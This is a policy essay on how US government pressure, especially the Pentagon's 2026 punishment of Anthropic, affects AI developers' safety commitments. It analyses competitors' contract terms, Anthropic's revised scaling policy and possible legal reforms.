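A developer that can block a forbidden use doesn't have to trust the customer. In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic can detect some harmful requests as they arrive and intervene. Claude Gov's monitor cannot intervene, and the two bans existed only in the contract. If the Pentagon had quietly used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably not have found out. The Pentagon must have taken the contract seriously, though, because officials willing to ignore the bans would have had little reason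 to fight for their removal.

A developer loses less by keeping a safety commitment that its competitors also keep. If every developer refuses a kind of work, the government cannot buy it from someone else. If one agrees, the others lose the sale and the work goes ahead anyway.

### A simple model

The following model is illustrative and its numbers are rough. A developer keeps a commitment if

*R* > *D* + *pL*

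where *R* is what the commitment is worth to the developer in a year, *D* is the yearly value of the contract it would lose by refusing, *L* is the loss from any further punishment, and *p* is the chance that the punishment holds, meaning that officials carry it out and the courts let it stand.

Suppose *D* is $0.1 billion, half the ceiling of Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement, and *L* is $3 billion, since Anthropic forecast losses of several billion. If *p* is 0, the developer keeps any commitment worth more than $0.1 billion to it. If *p* is 0.5, that threshold rises to $1.6 billion ($0.1 billion + 0.5 × $3 billion). Each percentage point of *p* adds $30 million.

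A court can therefore protect safety commitments without considering whether they are wise, because it lowers *p* by blocking a punishment and lowers *L* by narrowing one.

Splitting *R* into two parts lets us account for a rival. *V* is the value to the developer of keeping its word, including its founders' beliefs and its reputation with staff and customers. *H* is the value it places on preventing the forbidden use, and *s* is the chance that its refusal prevents that use, so *R* = *V* + *sH*. Suppose that *V* is $0.5 billion and *H* is $1.5 billion. If nobody else will do the work, *s* is 1 and *R* is $2 billion. If a capable rival is willing to sign, *s* might fall to 0.1, which would reduce *R* to $0.65 billion.

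| Chance that punishment holds | Threshold | No willing rival (*R* = $2 billion) | Willing rival (*R* = $0.65 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.1 billion | Keeps the commitment | Keeps it |
| 0.1 | $0.4 billion | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 0.5 | $1.6 billion | Keeps it | Gives it up |
| 0.9 | $2.8 billion | Gives it up | Gives it up |

With these numbers, losing the contract is never enough to make the developer give in, even if there is a rival. A threat with even odds of being carried out is enough only if there is a rival. The rival may also make the threat more credible, since officials can more easily punish a supplier they can replace. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors.

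The model assumes that officials will not punish a developer that gives in. If there is a chance *q* that they will, the threshold falls to *D* + (*p* − *q*)*L*. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2, the threshold is $1 billion instead of $1.6 billion. Some law firms settled with Trump and later received subpoenas, which suggests that *q* is not zero. Officials who want their threats to work need developers to believe their promises to stop.

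### What Anthropic gave up and kept

One company's choices cannot test the model properly, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what *R* was, and inferring it from what the company did would make the model true by definition. Still, the order of events is consistent with the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions during contract talks, but kept the two it cared about most even after Hegseth threatened to punish it.

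On 27 February Anthropic wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Any company facing such pressure has a reason to say this, whether or not it is true, because officials may not bother to threaten a company they think will never give in. Anthropic then bore the punishment, which is better evidence of its commitment than the statement.

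Anthropic also tried to reduce the punishment. Its lawsuit lowered the chance that the measures would last. In a later statement, it told customers that the designation "doesn't (and can't)" limit uses of Claude unrelated to their Pentagon contracts. If customers believed this, fewer would leave, and *L* would fall.

Anthropic kept its bans, but they did less to limit the Pentagon's use of AI as the department moved work off the company's models. By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

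### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It had previously stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) publishes parts of the contract and claims three "red lines" that bar the use of OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But OpenAI had accepted the phrase that Anthropic refused, which allowed the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes".

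The two companies protected their limits in different ways. The entries for OpenAI rely on its own account.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's terms from 2 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Whatever the usage policy allows | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
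| Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed | Excluded without a new agreement |
| Technical control | None over the two bans | Cloud-only use, with filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
| People who could notice a breach | The Pentagon and its contractors | Also OpenAI engineers with security clearances |

OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's. This is plausible for surveillance, if the filters work as described, because a developer that runs the model can detect and stop some misuse. For weapons, OpenAI relied partly on keeping its models off "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as those on board a drone. This makes autonomous weapons harder to build but doesn't rule them out, because a model in the cloud might control a weapon that has a good data link.

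The wording of OpenAI's contract was weaker than Anthropic's bans. The weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. One critic told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the policies from changing. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The text supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but it gives no date for "Department policy". Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

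OpenAI and the Pentagon then tightened the surveillance terms. The first version prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. The 2 March version also covers personal data that the government buys from companies, a practice that existing law does little to restrict. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, but it made the change within days of public criticism. Critics could object to specific wording because OpenAI had published it. The new clause still forbids only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it does not address one of Anthropic's worries, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

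Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's limits work. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the company had offered no proof that the contract would hold the Pentagon to those limits. The Pentagon's classified work would be hard to inspect under any contract, so this criticism applies to Anthropic's bans as well.

OpenAI says its staff can update filters while the military is using the model. That is more practical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. If officials objected to any supplier having such power, OpenAI's terms should have worried them more than Anthropic's. They may have cared less about a supplier's technical abilities than about whether it claimed a right to overrule them. The filters may also give OpenAI less freedom in practice than it describes, or the quarrel with Anthropic may have become personal. The published terms do not show which of these explanations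 is right.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX and OpenAI were already supplying tools for military use, and the new agreements extended that use to everyday operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). The phrase "lawful operational use" comes from a press release and is weak evidence of what each company's contract contains. Some may have negotiated limits like OpenAI's. But the Pentagon now had several willing suppliers, so in the model one developer's refusal prevents very little.

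One of the eight was Reflection, a startup that DW describes as making open-source AI. Such models may further weaken the limits that developers set. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that a government holding a model's weights can use them on its own terms, because no vendor can withdraw them. A government could therefore turn to an open-weight model when a closed developer refuses a use. The Pentagon still buys from OpenAI and Google, which suggests that it does not yet see open models as a full substitute, but closed developers' refusals will matter less as open models improve.

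### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

Anthropic weakened a different promise during the dispute. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework for catastrophic risks first published in 2023, as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which dropped the implied promise to pause, took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum.

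Some press coverage, including *What's behind Anthropic's Pentagon standoff, and its AI safety U-turn?* (Gaurav, 2026), treated the Pentagon's ultimatum and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment together. There is no public evidence that one caused the other, and the content of the changes makes it unlikely. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits from its usage policy, which the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a separate document that deals with other concerns. The Pentagon is not known to have asked Anthropic to drop the pause commitment. Anthropic also could not have written so long a policy in response to an ultimatum issued the same day, though the dispute had been going on since the autumn.

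Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic had stopped believing that its own restraint would prevent the harm, which is the rival problem from the model, without any threat from the government.

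*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, examines the changes. Anthropic kept all its existing protections, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons. But it no longer commits to its plan for security strong enough to stop theft by foreign states, and instead lists it as a recommendation for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

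Williams and Freund were unhappy with the rewrite at first but later came to see it more favourably. They noted that the old promise had been weaker than it looked, because an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in the second version, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. They also saw a problem with very burdensome promises, since a company that would have to pause if it admitted a model was dangerous has a reason not to admit it. They still feared that other developers, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own.

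A developer that expects the state to punish it for announcing a limit might keep the limit quiet or word it vaguely. The public would then find it harder to notice if the developer later dropped the limit.

### Promises that weakened without threats

In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, without any known threat from the government. It had made the pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that companies and governments in democracies should work together in a global competition for AI leadership. The change came two weeks after Trump took office, and Google may have been anticipating what officials would want. But it also had a commercial reason,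 because rivals were already selling to the military. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, under President Biden.

These cases make it harder to blame government pressure for every weakened safety commitment. A developer that leaves a market to its rivals loses sales even if no official threatens it. Anthropic's case differed because Hegseth threatened losses well beyond the contract.

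Informal pressure can also produce commitments. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and told them they had a responsibility to make their products safe. That July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and developing ways to label AI-generated content. Nine more had joined by the summer of 2024. No law required these commitments, although the administration was preparing an executive order and supported legislation. Nobody is known to have threatened a company that declined, so the episode looks more like persuasion than coercion, but the companies had reason to cooperate with officials who might soon regulate them.

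In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against detailed criteria based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average was lowest for protecting model weights, at 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

The scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored badly. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The study is therefore better evidence that nobody could check the promises than that companies broke them. It also covers a single period, so it does not show whether the companies' behaviour worsened. Still, the pledges contained no penalty and no system for reporting on compliance, so it is not surprising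 that they were unevenly kept.

Officials can use the same informal means to obtain stronger or weaker safeguards. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos led Anthropic to add a filter. But a commitment that a company makes to please one administration may not outlast it, because the next may want the opposite. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the officials who had promoted the 2023 pledges left office.

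### Has resistance paid?

Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's decision not to relax its bans, Townhall reported. They were a small share of the two companies' staff, but frontier developers compete for a limited number of researchers, some of whom care about how their work is used. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

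There is less evidence that customers rewarded Anthropic, though its total sales grew quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fortune put the figure for the same quarter of 2025 at $1.4 billion. The $567 million operating loss came mainly from expensive computing contracts, so it is weak evidence of the dispute's effects.

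The growth shows that Anthropic could hold out and prosper, but not that it prospered because it held out. Demand for AI was rising quickly, and Anthropic had released stronger models. More importantly, Judge Lin's injunction had blocked the harshest measures since 26 March. The boycott Hegseth announced was in force for less than four weeks, so the revenue figures cannot show how a year-long boycott would have affected the company. The narrower section 4713 designation remained in force throughout, which suggests that Anthropic could withstand it. But the appeals court upheld it only on 25 September, five days before the quarter ended, so the figures would not yet reflect any loss of customers caused by the ruling.

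Growth also reduced how much a threat could hurt Anthropic. The $3 billion loss in the model would have been more than two quarters' revenue for the company in the summer of 2025, but only about 16 days' revenue a year later. A smaller developer facing the same penalty could not have held out as easily.

But Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gave officials a new way to hurt it. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $59 billion at the midpoint. If a new quarrel with the government lowered the price by 5%, the company would raise about $3 billion less.

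Anthropic warned investors about this risk in the prospectus it published in October. The company wrote that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This could include investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff.

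Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that warnings about government policy are routine, especially for contractors. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus show that its lawyers considered political punishment worth disclosing, but not how likely they thought it was. The company's statement that it expected to continue its political advocacy is more telling, because a promise of restraint might have reassured some investors.

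Anthropic's structure should make it easier to keep commitments that cost money. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake will be able to elect a majority of the board, and the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Outside investors therefore could not easily replace the directors for refusing a profitable contract. They could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for computing. The trustees also have to consider the company's survival, so a government that can threaten that survival could influence them without holding any votes.

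## Can such pressure be legitimate, and what would limit its abuse?

A government that can threaten a developer's survival can sometimes change the developer's safety commitments. The Pentagon's supporters argue that the government should be able to do this in military work, because decisions about the use of force belong to people who answer to voters.

### The accountability argument

Thayer put the argument briefly for the America First Policy Institute the day after Judge Lin's ruling. Spelled out, it goes like this:

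1. Voters should be able to remove the people who decide about war and policing, or the people who appointed them.
2. Nobody elects a supplier's executives, and the public cannot dismiss them.
3. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Choosing among the lawful options is a policy decision.
4. A supplier that builds its product into military systems, but forbids some lawful uses of it, takes part in that decision.
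5. The government should therefore insist that no such supplier keeps this power, and replace any that won't give it up.

The argument holds even if the supplier means no harm. A commander whose staff have trained on one model for a year may find that the developer bans its use in the next mission, and installing another model may take months. Until then, the developer's preferences limit what the commander can do. Readers who approve of Anthropic's two bans can consider a company that forbade the army to use its model to defend an ally because the owner did business with the attacker. Most people would want the government to replace that supplier quickly.

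Thayer also concedes that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business". He objects to companies that want the benefits of being embedded in military systems while reserving "a private veto over lawful operations". His argument therefore supports replacing Anthropic, but not punishing a company for declining.

### Is refusing to sell a veto?

Anthropic did not have a veto, because it could not block the Pentagon's use of Claude. It offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers and soon lost most of the work to rivals.

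Drug companies offer a useful comparison. In 2016 Pfizer barred its distributors from selling certain drugs to prisons for use in executions, which are lawful in many American states. Other manufacturers had already done the same. States looked for new suppliers, changed their methods, or postponed executions. Pfizer made a lawful policy harder to carry out without overruling any court or legislature.

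A refusal to sell is therefore weaker than a veto, though not politically neutral, and it becomes more like a veto as alternatives disappear. If every capable developer refused the same use and no open model was good enough, the armed forces would have to do without AI for that use. In 2026 the Pentagon had several willing suppliers, so the fourth premise described a temporary inconvenience more than a loss of control.

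### Does "lawful" settle the matter?

The accountability argument also assumes that the law already defines what officials may do. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology disputed this assumption about surveillance in a brief supporting Anthropic, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

Their main example is data that agencies buy, such as the phone locations that apps collect and brokers sell. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had been buying smartphone location data, including data from phones in the United States, for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the American records. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain data from communications companies, but it does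 not cover purchases from brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a suspect's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency regards that as a narrow decision that does not address purchases.

AI makes this gap more serious. A purchased dataset may contain the movements of thousands of phones without their owners' names. A model can match the phones to people and combine their movements with browsing records and social media posts. This work once took teams of analysts weeks or months. Each step may be lawful, but neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has considered the combined result.

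Officials may also interpret the law in secret. For nearly a decade the National Security Agency collected records of virtually every phone call in the United States under a statute covering records "relevant" to an investigation. The public did not know how broadly the government interpreted that word. Voters cannot punish officials for a decision they do not know about, so the accountability argument is weakest for secret programmes, where a developer's limits might matter most.

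The government's defenders can argue that gaps in the law should be fixed by legislation, and that a company's executives are no more entitled than officials to fill them. The ACLU and CDT brief lends this argument some support by citing reports that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' communications. The public had no say in where Anthropic drew that line. But until Congress acts, either the agency or its supplier will set the practical limit, and the agency is not neutral because it wants the data. If the supplier declines to take part, the agency can still make its case to Congress or to another supplier.

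### Why punishment needs its own justification

Some of Anthropic's supporters accept nearly all of the accountability argument. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, told the appeals court in Washington that the government may decline to contract with companies that cannot meet its terms, but objected that officials had "blacklisted and boycotted" Anthropic across the government. In *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) likewise thought that officials could simply have ended the contract. To show how far the boycott reached, he quotes Judge Lin's example of a company that could not have been a defense contractor because it used Claude to run its customer service chatbot.

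Officials could try to justify a penalty like this by pointing to a security flaw that also endangers other customers, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models. They could also argue that a harsh penalty would deter other suppliers from making demands once the Pentagon depends on them. It probably would, but by threatening companies with a penalty for declining the government's business, which Thayer says they may do. The Pentagon could instead prevent the problem with a contract term that requires suppliers to keep providing a model for a set period after any disagreement.

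Officials cannot use democratic authority to excuse skipping steps that Congress required, because voters elect Congress as well as the president. Congress told the Pentagon to report which milder measures it had considered, and Hegseth's letters did not include this information.

### The rule-of-law objection

Another objection applies even when officials are pursuing a good end. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, including deciding every case on the spot, keeping his rules secret and ignoring them himself. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed badly enough in any of these ways had not made bad law but no law at all. For government pressure on companies, the objection comes down to four requirements:

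- *General rules.* Officials who must apply a rule to their friends will think harder about how severe it should be.
- *Published reasons.* Outsiders can compare a stated reason with the evidence and with how officials treat other companies.
- *A hearing.* The target can correct mistakes, such as Emil Michael's belief that Anthropic could shut down Claude during a war.
- *Review.* Somebody other than the official who made the accusation decides whether it is true.

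The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why informal power is worrying even when nobody uses it. On his account, people are unfree if somebody else can interfere with them at will, just as a slave with a kind master is unfree. A developer that depends on an official's goodwill for its export licences may start guessing what the official wants, and so lose some independence without ever being threatened.

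Defenders of discretion reply that a government cannot buy weapons or respond to a new danger by making general rules. GSA, for example, took about seven months to turn its first draft AI clause into a final one. Contracting also requires an agency to pick one supplier over others. These are good reasons for letting officials choose the government's suppliers, but not for letting them control a supplier's business with everyone else.

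The objection also applies to less of the official conduct than the government's critics sometimes suggest. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause may be unwise, but it is a general rule that covers every AI contractor, and the department announced it months before enforcing it. The objection does apply to the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which named one company, took effect at once and came with insults instead of findings.

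### The hard case: pressure in favour of safety

Officials have also used informal pressure to make AI safer. In June 2026, for example, they issued an order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6.

If the release of a dangerous model can't be undone, an official who waits seven months for a general rule may act too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, so other countries could not be sure that a developer had deleted every copy.

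This reasoning is strongest when a developer is about to publish its weights. But Anthropic ran Fable on servers it could access and switched the model off for every customer within hours. Officials could have asked for a pause, heard Anthropic's reply, and still stopped the model the same week, although attackers might have used the flaw in the meantime.

| | Measures against Anthropic, February–March | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | White House safety accord, September |
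|---|---|---|---|
| Who was affected | One company, and anyone dealing with it | One company and all its users of the two models | Six companies that signed |
| Reasons given | Public accusations; Anthropic saw the Pentagon's reasoning only after suing | A security threat, without details, by a company source's account | Shared safety goals |
| Chance to answer | None before the decision | A few hours of phone calls | Talks before and after signing |
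| Court review | Two courts | Very little, because Congress exempted most export decisions | No order to review |

By these standards, the June safety order did little better than the designation on giving reasons and a hearing, and worse on court review. Anyone who condemned the designation because the government gave Anthropic no hearing should also have objected to the June order.

### Must a critic of one reject both?

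Judging pressure by its purpose, and supporting it only when it makes AI safer, is a poor guide for designing institutions. The officials who use a power next year may disagree about what safety means, and Hegseth also believed that he was protecting the country. Anyone who defends an unreviewable power because they trust the officials who hold it now should expect that officials they don't trust will hold it later.

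A better distinction, following Wertheimer, rests on what the developer has a claim to. Refusing to help with surveillance exposes nobody to a new danger from the developer's product, whereas releasing a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks may expose millions. A developer has a reasonable claim not to be forced into military work it objects to, but no claim to put strangers at serious risk. Stopping a dangerous release therefore needs less justification than punishing a refusal.

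But this difference justifies an emergency power, and rules can limit that power. Officials could issue an order immediately for a fixed period, say ten days, but would then have to give written reasons, hear the developer and persuade a judge to extend it. The Fable order lasted 18 days without any of these safeguards. A critic of the Pentagon's conduct can consistently accept such temporary orders and still criticize how officials handled Fable.

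The September accord is harder to classify. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls". On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls "nonbinding". Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

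Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, published on a small technology news site, that the accord carries no penalties. It therefore looks like persuasion, as the 2023 White House pledges did. But Faisal also names the task force's chairman as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office has a say in excluding suppliers from government purchases. Nobody is known to have threatened a signatory, though companies that had watched the government punish Anthropic that spring might have hesitated to refuse. The accord would be easier to defend if companies could openly decline to sign without losing anything.

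### What pressure does to a commitment's legitimacy

A limit that a company sets alone has some authority, because it governs the company's own conduct and the company takes the blame if the limit is wrong. But when a few developers supply most of the world's strongest models, their usage policies work a little like public policy, although nobody voted for them and the companies can rewrite them. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons and announcing changes in advance. Outside scrutiny also helps, as when criticism led OpenAI to tighten its surveillance terms.

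Dropping a limit under threat does not make the result more democratic. No legislature has voted on the new terms, and the official who made the threat may never have to defend them in public. If a developer loosens its policy soon after a call from the Pentagon, outsiders also cannot tell whether it changed its mind or gave in, and they may start to doubt its other promises. The same is true of limits that a company adds under pressure. Anthropic's new filter for Fable may have been good engineering, a concession to get its model back, or both.

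Writing a limit into law solves several of these problems. The same limit then binds every developer, a court can enforce it, and the next administration cannot remove it informally. It can also protect a developer from pressure. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so a company that an official privately asks to ignore its framework can answer that doing so would break the law. More laws may soon offer this protection, because *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports signs of agreement on requiring developers to publish such frameworks.

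But companies can also influence the law. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought that the draft was much weaker than a leading bill in Congress and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. A legislature may also set a lower standard than the most careful company would. Congress could, for example, authorize surveillance that a developer finds abhorrent. The accountability argument would be strongest in that case, but Thayer's position would still allow the developer to decline the work.

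### Notice and a hearing

One reform would require the Pentagon to tell a supplier what it is accused of, and hear its reply, before applying the supply-chain label. Section 4713 already requires this except in urgent cases, while section 3252 does not. The Hesai ruling suggests that the Constitution often requires it anyway, but in Anthropic's case the appeals court accepted a hearing after the label was applied, and the company has asked it to reconsider that ruling. Congress could settle the matter by requiring notice under both laws and, whenever an agency acts first, a prompt hearing by a set deadline.

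A hearing would catch factual mistakes and force officials to write down their reasons before they act. It would do less to stop an official who has already decided and treats the hearing as a formality. It also would not apply to a presidential social media post, a contract that an agency quietly lets lapse, or an export order.

### A narrower definition of supply-chain risk

The appeals court defined supply-chain risk broadly. The majority read "manipulate" to mean control and, as CCIA explains, "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Judge Henderson objected that under this reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certainly a risk. She thought Congress had been concerned with subversive acts carried out by deception.

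Congress could adopt her view by requiring deception or hostile intent. Leaders from defence, business and civil society had already written to the armed services committees on 5 March 2026, calling the use of section 3252 against an American company a profound departure from its purpose (FAI, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, 2026). Industry groups made a similar complaint. One told NOTUS, in *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*, that companies and the government should settle contract disputes by negotiating, and that emergency powers should be used only in emergencies.

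The annual defence authorization bill would be a natural place for the change. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, wrote in July that both chambers' versions reflected efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and that legislators were adding supply-chain provisions. Courts could also narrow the law. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that the designation lacked an "intelligible principle", the minimum guidance Congress must give when it delegates power. That argument is unlikely to succeed, since the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935.

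A narrower definition would stop officials from treating an open refusal as sabotage. The Pentagon could still drop the supplier, use contract terms to keep the supplier's model out of other firms' military products, and apply any form of pressure that doesn't depend on the label.

### Disclosure of private demands

No general federal law makes officials report their efforts to influence companies, although companies must report much of their lobbying of the government. A disclosure rule could require officials to file a short record of the request and its legal authority whenever they ask a frontier developer to change a model, a policy or a release date. Agencies could publish the records after a few months and send classified ones to congressional committees. Federal law already requires something similar in formal agency proceedings, where officials must put improper private contacts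 on the public record.

The records would help plaintiffs meet the test in *Murthy* by showing at least that the official made the request. They might also deter officials from making requests they would not want to defend. But an official who wants to avoid the rule can hint at a request in private, and a company that fears losing a licence may comply without being asked. Disclosure would not have helped with the penalties that followed the February ultimatum either, because Trump and Hegseth announced them themselves. The rule could also discourage the frank talks about security flaws that developers need to have with the government, so it would have to distinguish sharing information from making demands.

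### Laws on autonomous weapons and surveillance

Congress could also decide the questions that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed. If a statute banned mass surveillance of Americans with purchased data, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude that surveillance, and the developer would not need its own ban.

The laws passed so far mostly require oversight rather than forbid particular uses. According to Lawfare, the defence act for 2026 gives Congress more information about the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, including its legal analysis of them, and requires intelligence agencies to track whether their AI systems are safe and lawful. The act also created a committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI, according to the research institute LawAI.

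Proposals for 2027 went further. The Senate's defence bill would require rules on testing, verification and human oversight before the Pentagon prototypes or fields AI in weapons, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that listed among the risks of advanced AI both weapons without meaningful human control and AI surveillance that raises constitutional problems. It is unclear whether the House adopted it. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up.

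These laws would publicly settle the substance of some disputes. They would not stop an official from interpreting them loosely in secret, and people under secret surveillance can seldom prove it in court. They also would not protect a developer that officials punish over a limit the laws do not cover.

### Agreements between developers

Developers could try to protect their usage limits by adopting them together, so that none would lose a contract to a rival for refusing a use.

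The obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts joint refusals by competitors to serve a customer. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, despite considerable public sympathy for the lawyers. Safety concerns do not automatically excuse agreements among competitors either. In 1978 the Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

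Developers could reply that they were not seeking higher prices and that the public would benefit. A court might well weigh those points, but the customer would be the federal government, whose own lawyers decide whether to sue. Ferguson's FTC has already treated coordinated advertising boycotts as a possible antitrust violation. An agreement meant to protect developers from selective enforcement could give officials a new reason to investigate them.

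Some forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Each developer can announce its own limits without consulting the others. Developers can lobby Congress together, which antitrust law generally protects. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, although that gives officials another favour to grant or refuse. A common limit would still fail if one capable developer stayed out, and several had already accepted the Pentagon's terms by May 2026.

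### The frontier AI bills

In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. They wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable for voting on its own proposals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By early December, the most serious proposals were the three bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous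 ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discussion draft | New bill | Revised bill |
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, with one Republican among them | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main control | Binding government standards, limits on the pace of development, and liability for harm to others | Government approval before release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal standards |

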